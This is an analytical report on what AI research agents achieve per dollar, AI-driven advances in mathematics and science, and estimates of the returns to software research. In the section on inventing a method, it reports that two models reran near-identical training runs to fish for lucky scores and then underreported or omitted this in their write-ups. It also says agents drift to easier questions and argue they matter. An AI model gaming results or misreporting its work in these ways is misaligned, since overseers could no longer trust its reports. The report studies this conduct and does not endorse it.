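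Researchers could gather evidence more easily from past improvements of this kind, by removing them one at a time and in combination to see which depend on others. Many agents could have found the improvements at the same time if most of them work on their own, but would have had to find them in order if the later ones work only because of the earlier ones.

Results from NanoGPT may also lead to overly optimistic estimates for larger models. Prime Intellect's runs used an average of 1.4 hours on a single chip, so an agent could learn from one run and start the next on the same day. When a run takes three months, researchers have to choose many of their experiments before they know the results of earlier ones.

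## What AI research agents achieve for the money spent

A company that wants faster progress can spend its next $10,000 on agents or on people, and the better choice depends on how much it has already spent. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts. Those agents were far weaker than current ones, but newer agents have also started fast and slowed down early on some problems.

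### The budget at which people become better value

In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed a way to put a number on this pattern. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. With less money the agent gets further, and with more money people do. (An agent that stayed ahead of people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.)

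METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to about a minute and a half.

METR first estimated what this progress cost. Two contestants who had set 25 of the records recalled spending about 140 hours on six of them, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, and corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate. The result was about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

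The average record probably took more work than the 24 hours estimated from the interviews. One of the two contestants had spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The hours per record seem to have stayed level while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. If λ is 1, that implies a β near zero for human work on this problem, though METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

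METR then ran six AI models on the problem, starting from a record set in March 2026 and spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Training times vary a little by chance, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast only by chance. When METR re-tested the results, the gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer judged only 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's good enough to accept, because some of the changes were tricks that worked only just before the end of training.

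The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR estimates that about $250,000 of human labour went into the contest, far more than even the largest of these sums. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the agents' costs, and METR thinks a better set-up could reduce them considerably. The same gains would then cost less, but they probably wouldn't be much larger.

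### Improvements within reach

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, ten such agents may not beat ten people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

Let h be the share of possible improvements that an agent is able to find, x_A and x_H the money spent on agents and on people, and r_A and r_H the rates at which they find what remains. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

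h·e^(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − h)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that agents can find, which people also look for, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose agents can find 30 percent of the possible improvements to a program. For each $1,000 spent on agents, they find about 10 percent of the remaining improvements they are able to find, while people find about 1 percent of all remaining improvements for each $1,000 spent on them. The table shows the share of all improvements found.

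| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19 percent | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| $20,000 | 26 percent | 18 percent | 27 percent |
| $50,000 | 30 percent | 39 percent | 46 percent |
| $100,000 | 30 percent | 63 percent | 67 percent |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $34,000. Agents find 26 percent of the improvements with the first $20,000 and less than 4 percent more with the next $20,000. In the best mix, the company spends the first $13,500 on agents and everything after that on people. People would need about $25,000 to find as much as the agents do for $13,500. The company still switches to people well before the horizon, because beyond $13,500 the next dollar achieves more if it goes to a person.

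A better model raises h. If h went from 30 to 50 percent, another fifth of the improvements would come within reach, and progress would jump and then slow again. The standard idea production function can't reproduce this, because it has a single stock of ideas and doesn't distinguish easy improvements from deep ones. Earlier work by people doesn't change the comparison, because they find easy and deep improvements in equal proportion, but earlier work by agents does, because it uses up the easy ones. METR's starting record already included some work by agents, which may have shortened the horizons it measured.

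Cunningham and Shetty suggest, on a very loose reading of the evidence, that an agent in March 2026 could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work before it stalled. The real limit is probably less sharp than the one in their model. In METR's tests, the newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, up to several thousand dollars. Value for money still fell steeply, since the second $1,000 bought about as much improvement as the next $2,000.

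### Borrowed and invented ideas

METR also traced the ideas behind the speedrun's first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented during the contest by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. By METR's rough estimates, each 1 percent gain takes about eight times as many hours with an invented idea as with a borrowed one.

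An agent that is good at borrowing would therefore have been extremely useful in 2024, but it has less to contribute now that people have borrowed most of what was easy to borrow. The contest's speed measure also undervalues invention, because it doesn't count how useful an invented idea can be elsewhere. Muon, a training method that a contestant invented for the third record, cut training time by 21 percent, and developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger.

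The official history credits four of the 77 records to an AI agent working with a person. METR classified none of the four as a deep idea, but many recent human records weren't deep either, and four cases are too few for a comparison. One of the agents noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months.

Prime Intellect used two agents to beat the human record for the number of training steps, and these agents also relied on other people's ideas. In one stage of the project, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on their starting point. Human contestants later overtook them, and the agents regained the lead by building on the newest human ideas. Claude Code found one of the most important of these ideas mainly because a restart led it to look again at what people had published.

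The agents also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code do this thoroughly, its best result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human record. The whole project used some 14,000 hours of chip time. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost $35,000, which is a lot of money for a lead of 2 percent. (The chips would otherwise have been idle, so the real cost was lower.)

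### Choosing the next experiment

Agents can also waste money by running the wrong experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the model then decides what to try next. The test used eight unpublished AI research tasks, each with 40 hours on a single chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same rules and with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

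The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent gains are mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

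Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra reasoning is worth its cost. They made one model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for results. This raised the total cost by 53 percent and the efficiency of its experiments by 38 percent, although the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes a small loss. Newer models also make better use of a long run. In 21 percent of its runs, GPT-5 was still improving its solution in the last quarter of the time, compared with 43 percent for Fable 5.1.

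Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 solutions by AI models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either. People and models both mostly combined known techniques, so these tasks probably don't show which are better at inventing new ones or give much support to the apple-picking model.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test for Epoch AI in which two AI models had to invent a training method. Human researchers had recently published a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen that paper, and each got 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a new method that worked as well.

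GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A person therefore has to check everything such agents report, which adds human labour to the cost of using them.

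The comparison was demanding because the human method was chosen after it had succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams with the same 3,000 hours would have failed to find anything as good. But the agents had other problems besides a lack of ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still didn't fully match its results.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that most tests of AI research agents cover narrow problems where success is easy to verify. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished human projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to convince of a different answer.

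Agents also have trouble writing and judging research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions well but the concrete approaches far less well, though a good proposal that no human pursued would count as a miss. In a test by Anthropic that asked which of two proposals was better, Fable 5 agreed with experienced safety researchers 60 percent of the time. Other human researchers agreed with them 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

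### How the tests can all be right

A model can choose experiments better than the best of several experts while other models fail to produce one acceptable piece of research, because the tests involve different tasks.

| Test | What the agent had to decide | Feedback | Who wrote the code | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's speedrun test | How to speed up an existing program | A slightly noisy score after each run | The agent | Training 1.5 percent faster |
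| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiments to run on a set problem | A quick and reliable score | A separate coding agent | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Owen and Bye | What new training method to try | A score that varied by chance | The agent | 15 percent of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | How to answer an open question | The judgement of experts | The agent | Both results rejected |

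When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 write its own code instead of using the coding agent, its score hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84), so splitting the work with the agent doesn't explain its performance on short tasks. Coding may matter more in long projects like the one Owen and Bye set, where models struggled to carry out a method they already knew.

Feedback seems to matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's score fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, and a weaker model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, chance could account for the drop, and the experts used for comparison had still seen their scores. But the drop is large, and most real research lacks a reliable score.

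Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in the other three tests, except for the two that already knew the human method. If research taste does double every three months, a few months' difference in age could explain much of the contrast.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. In October agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

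The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, twice what a person earns in eight hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This suggests that OpenAI expects a good return but doesn't prove that the company gets one. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and researchers don't spend their own money.

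Whether an agent is worth using depends on both its success rate and the cost of checking its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $150 an hour, for a total of $450. An agent's attempt costs $20, and a person needs 15 minutes, or about $38, to check whether it worked. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, each attempt costs $58 and saves $112 on average. If checking takes an hour, each attempt costs $170, which is more than it saves. With a success rate of 79 percent, the agent would still be well worth using even at that higher cost.

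Real work appears to be much harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the longest tasks agents can complete with an 80 percent success rate. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

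Researchers at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". An earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), defines such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

This kind of collaboration, which the apple-picking model leaves out, can be productive. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training program with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The gain came from a better agent rather than more agents. Such figures also go out of date quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that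 the agents' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Work that runs out and work that keeps arriving

Monitoring training runs, unlike the speedrun, is work that never ends, because each new run needs monitoring however well agents monitored the last one. A company with twice as many runs can therefore use about twice as much agent labour. The same is true of fixing faults or fitting a published technique to a new program. The returns to adding agents depend on how much research is going on, since ten agents watching the same run are hardly better than two.

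Returns diminish much sooner when agents keep trying to improve the same program, as in the speedrun. Restarting them without their memories can help, as it did in the experiments with agent teams, but it doesn't enable them to find deeper kinds of improvement. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do best where they can test ideas cheaply, such as in improving the instructions and software around a finished model. They expect less from agents in the initial training of large models, where testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

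New ideas can replenish the supply of easy improvements, as they did for Prime Intellect's agents, but the number of agents then matters less than how often new ideas arrive. If human inventions open up ten easy improvements a month, agents can't keep finding more than ten a month, however many agents there are. More agents would find them sooner, which has some value, but only better agents or more human inventors would raise the monthly total.

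There is little evidence so far that spending more on agents helps them invent new methods. In Owen and Bye's test, 3,000 hours of chip time gave the agents more chances to get a lucky score but did not lead them to a useful new method. The test covered only one invention and a few models, so it is weak evidence about what a larger or more varied group of agents could find.

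## More proofs and more papers: mathematics and science with AI labour

AI agents have struggled to invent a training method, but in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. 2025 and 2026 were in effect a huge, unplanned trial of adding research labour, without a control group. The number of important discoveries in mathematics jumped. The number of scientific papers doubled in two years, but there is much less evidence that knowledge grew as fast.

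### A third of the most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In six months, people and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so the rate rose at least 68-fold. The most famous of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with the company's internal Claude models.

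Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems, 95 of which were resolved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of those, and people alone resolved seven.

Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A sceptic might have expected AI to find mostly counterexamples, because a single number can disprove a claim about all whole numbers, and thousands of agents can look in different places at once. The share of counterexamples was similar in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among those results, or 21 percent.

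OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Leech and his co-authors put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay a professional for one to nine working days, which is cheap for problems that specialists had left unsolved.

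### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and about a hundred mathematicians wrote some 15,000 pages to prove that their list of these groups was complete. In 2026 staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

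The agents began with a plan of the theorems they had to prove. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 100 milestones and about two million separate declarations, which are individual definitions and theorems. Once a plan states a theorem exactly, one agent can use it to prove a later theorem while another agent is still proving the first. Agents can therefore work at the same time on steps that mathematicians had to take in order. Lean also checks whether each piece is right, so nobody has to read two million pieces before putting them together. In Trammell's terms, Lean is a very good parallelization technology.

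Mathematicians had found the proof decades earlier, so most of the original discovery was over before the agents started. The agents still had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, the largest of which needed a different route to one theorem, and the project produced one new result in group theory. The project is strong evidence that agents can divide up the work of carrying out a plan, but weaker evidence that they can divide up the work of finding one. Axiom did not repeat the project with fewer agents, so nobody can calculate λ from it.

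Other people also have to be able to use the result. In November Axiom published a Lean version of a standard 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Researchers and agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against calls to translate everything as fast as possible, because they think a badly done version would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

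### Twice as many papers

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its submissions for three Septembers:

| September | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10 percent |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 40 percent |

If submissions had kept growing by 10 percent a year, arXiv would have received about 25,000 in September 2026, roughly 15,000 fewer than it did. Some of the extra papers surely contain good work, but arXiv's moderators complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope". They also saw more "salami papers", as the Chinese technology reporter 闻乐 (2026) recounts. These split one piece of research into several submissions, which raises the number of papers without adding to knowledge.

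On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to whoever submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns submitting. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

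Studies of individual researchers also find that AI users publish more. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints and tracked how many papers each author posted. Authors who seemed to have started using language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on two other preprint sites. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be accepted by a journal if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Editors can therefore no longer use complex prose as a quick, rough guide to which papers deserve attention.

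Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But AI use was also associated with a roughly 5 percent narrower range of topics, because scientists moved towards subjects with plenty of data. Each scientist can gain from this while science as a whole explores less, and the evidence on crowded fields suggests that this makes the added papers worth less. Neither study was an experiment, so part of the difference in output may reflect who chooses to use AI. The papers in the second study also go back decades, and much of the AI in them was far simpler than today's agents.

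Much of the early growth in papers probably came from help with writing rather than from agents that do research. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, in which only 20 percent regularly used coding agents. Use of these agents began to surge in late December 2025. Fourie also found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to the end of 2025.

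### An enzyme with no known job

Biology shows a gap between proposing something new and finding out what it is. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to cut up viral DNA and biologists use to edit genes. The search took some 20,000 hours of agent time, about as many hours as one person works in ten years. The task was easy to divide because each agent could search a different part of the data.

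By early October nobody knew what the enzymes did. To find out, biologists normally have to make them, mix them with other molecules or living cells, and see what happens. More agents would do little to speed up this work.

It is also unclear how much of the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times's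 *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Anthropic's account and Mestre's can both be true, since two groups can find the same thing independently. If both are, the search partly duplicated what a human team already knew, and the agents added less to knowledge than the announcement suggested. If people steered the search, the agents also deserve less credit for what it found.

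### Nine lines instead of 199 pages

Mathematics has an advantage over biology and most publishing because a computer can do much of the checking. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages and came with a Lean proof. Lean guarantees that the proof is valid, so a reader only has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Leech and his co-authors report that the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

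About 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains that AI-written Lean code still needs some testing before people rely on it. It also notes that OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none with a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

When people have to do all the checking, however, AI can increase the number of advances while reducing the number that people learn about. Suppose that reviewers can examine 20,000 papers a month and that one paper in ten contains a real advance. If there are 20,000 papers, reviewers find 2,000 advances. Now suppose that AI doubles the number of papers to 40,000, but only 6 percent of them contain an advance. There are now 2,400 advances, but reviewers who examine half of the papers at random find only 1,200.

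Real reviewers don't choose at random, which weakens the effect, and arXiv's moderators screen papers rather than judge their value. But the moderators are volunteers, and September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. This is an exaggeration, since authors can publish elsewhere, but it fairly describes what happens when the number of papers grows faster than the number of readers.

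Reviewing is a limit in mathematics too. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests against an event at which participants use $2 million of AI credits to attack open problems. It argues that mathematicians then have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or credit. Lean can take over much of the verification but none of the explaining. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is confident that people could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them. The mathematician Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway, but he offers this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction.

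### Somebody has to pose the problem

Open problems in mathematics usually have exact statements, but making them exact often takes work. Many of AI's successes have been on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing them, worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Counts of solved problems can also mislead. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", but some changed only because someone had rediscovered or verified an old solution.

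Agents do worse when nobody gives them a clear target. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave agents the main questions from three machine-learning papers but not the answers. Two existing systems recovered about 14 to 21 percent of the papers' findings. Du and Chung's system, in which six agents choose their directions independently, recovered 63 percent with the same amount of experiment time. It includes a supervisor that makes agents stick to the direction they proposed, and regular prompts to consider whether the work matters. On one task, removing both reduced the share of findings recovered from 76 to 58 percent. Without them, agents tend to drift towards easier questions and then argue that those questions are important.

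Good problems may also run out. At the same rate of solutions, the remaining 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 would last about 13 months. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, worries that people are using up good open problems faster than new ones appear. Anyone can invent a problem, such as computing a very distant digit of pi, but most such problems lead nowhere. Tao compares this to a country surrounded by sea but lacking drinking water. In *mathematics and compounding*, Davies (2026) concludes that AI will bring a single large jump, and that progress will then slow to the rate at which people find new things to be interested in.

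That may be too pessimistic, because solutions also open up new work. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and researchers outside the company soon built on it. But the 68-fold rise is partly due to mathematicians clearing a backlog that took generations to build, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a permanent new rate of discovery.

### Where cheap checking was not enough

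Easy checks and clear problems explain much of the rise in discovery, but not all of it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records from August, found the sharpest rise in the discovery of software security flaws, which people can often confirm by making a program fail.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by late June |
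| OpenSSL, which encrypts it | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

The added discoveries were smaller on average. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. One security company counted 45 percent more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers had exploited. However, attackers often exploit flaws later.

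The chess program Stockfish doesn't fit this explanation well. Its goal is very clear, and anyone can test a change by having two versions play thousands of games. Yet it has improved at about the same pace since 2013, and the survey found no sign that AI had sped it up. One possible reason is that few people would pay much for a slightly stronger chess program, whereas companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Another is that past work has left few improvements to find.

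Progress can also speed up quickly after a long flat period. In August the survey found no acceleration in the theory of matrix multiplication. The best exponent, a measure of how much arithmetic the task needs, was about 2.37 and had barely fallen since 1990. By the end of November OpenAI had proved that the true value is 9/4, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

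### More agents or better ones

The number of agents and their ability rose together, so we can't tell from the totals which mattered more. In mathematics, ability seems to have mattered more. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results. Companies could also have run thousands of copies of their 2024 models on the same problems, but it is very hard to believe they would have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

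The number of agents still mattered, because each problem got one agent and there were thousands of problems. As long as untried problems of similar difficulty remain, ten times as many attempts should solve about ten times as many problems, so λ is close to 1 on such a backlog. Nobody has published how much a second, tenth or hundredth agent adds on a problem that the first failed to solve. OpenAI's release left more than 3,600 such problems.

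A better test would give an older model a hundred times the budget on the same 4,000 problems and compare its results with the newer model's. If the older model caught up, more agents could replace better ones. If it still failed on problems the newer model solved, the new results came from ability that more copies couldn't supply. Outsiders can't make this comparison from what OpenAI has published, because it released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

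## Measured returns to research in AI software

Improving AI software, unlike proving a theorem, can give a company more researchers. If a program needs half as much computing power, the company can run twice as many copies of it on the same chips. If those copies do AI research, each improvement supplies some of the labour for the next one.

Whether progress then feeds on itself depends on r, the return to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort S is then proportional to software efficiency A, and the growth equation becomes

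(dA/dt)/A = constant · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate how returns to research affect the pace of progress with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose it takes two papers, and so two months, to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes three papers, which the two finish in a month and a half, but slows down if it takes six, which they finish in three months.

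People still direct most AI research, so nobody can observe this loop without human involvement. Economists instead estimate r from human researchers' past progress and assume that AI researchers would face the same difficulties.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When technology grows steadily, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill calculated r for language models, using OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025 to measure effort. Because the quantities grow so fast, they used continuous growth rates, each of which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity grows in a year.

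| | Yearly multiple | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.10 |
| Computing power | 3.7 | 1.30 |
| Staff | 2.3 | 0.85 |

Weighting computing and staff by their shares of research spending, two thirds and one third, gives a growth rate for research effort of ⅔ × 1.30 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15. Dividing efficiency's growth rate, 1.10, by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues show that spending shares equal the inputs' elasticities if a company spends its research money as effectively as it can. In their own, rougher calculation, efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is exactly 1.

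The method fails if growth isn't steady, and growth may not be steady now. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than before, and its effect on progress could take years to appear in full.

### Chess, solvers and image recognition

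Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made the first systematic estimates of r for software. Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on proposed changes, and output by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole idea production function to 255 data points, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That estimate is compatible with an r slightly above 1, but not with 2.4. Simple division therefore overestimated r by a factor of about three in the only software field with good enough data to check it.

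The fit also gives a λ of 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by 31 percent. Few data sets can separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues also tried to do so with Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, but research effort and productivity there have risen almost exactly in step, so for this purpose the 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25 but couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

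For the chess result, the number of tests is a poor guide to how many researchers were working, because tests use computers as well as people. People may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case good ideas would cause some of the effort.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people who published on the subject.

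| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

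SAT solvers have the highest r even though they improved much more slowly than computer vision, because r measures progress relative to the growth in effort. The figures imply that the number of authors doubled about every eight years for SAT solvers and about every 13 months for computer vision.

These estimates deserve much less weight than the one for chess. Each rests on a single observation, so it depends heavily on the assumptions Erdil and colleagues started from. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers comes from one sentence in a paper's abstract, the claim that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this claim with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

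The data also measure something slightly different from the computing needed to run each AI researcher, which affects how many a company can run. The computer vision figure concerns the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns the amount of experience a program needs. An r of 1.4 for training efficiency therefore doesn't show that the loop would accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to language models, using the number of papers to measure effort. Their central estimate of r was well above 1 and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, but again very uncertain. The estimate for language models based on OpenAI's staff and computing power was 0.96.

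### Two upward adjustments and a cut

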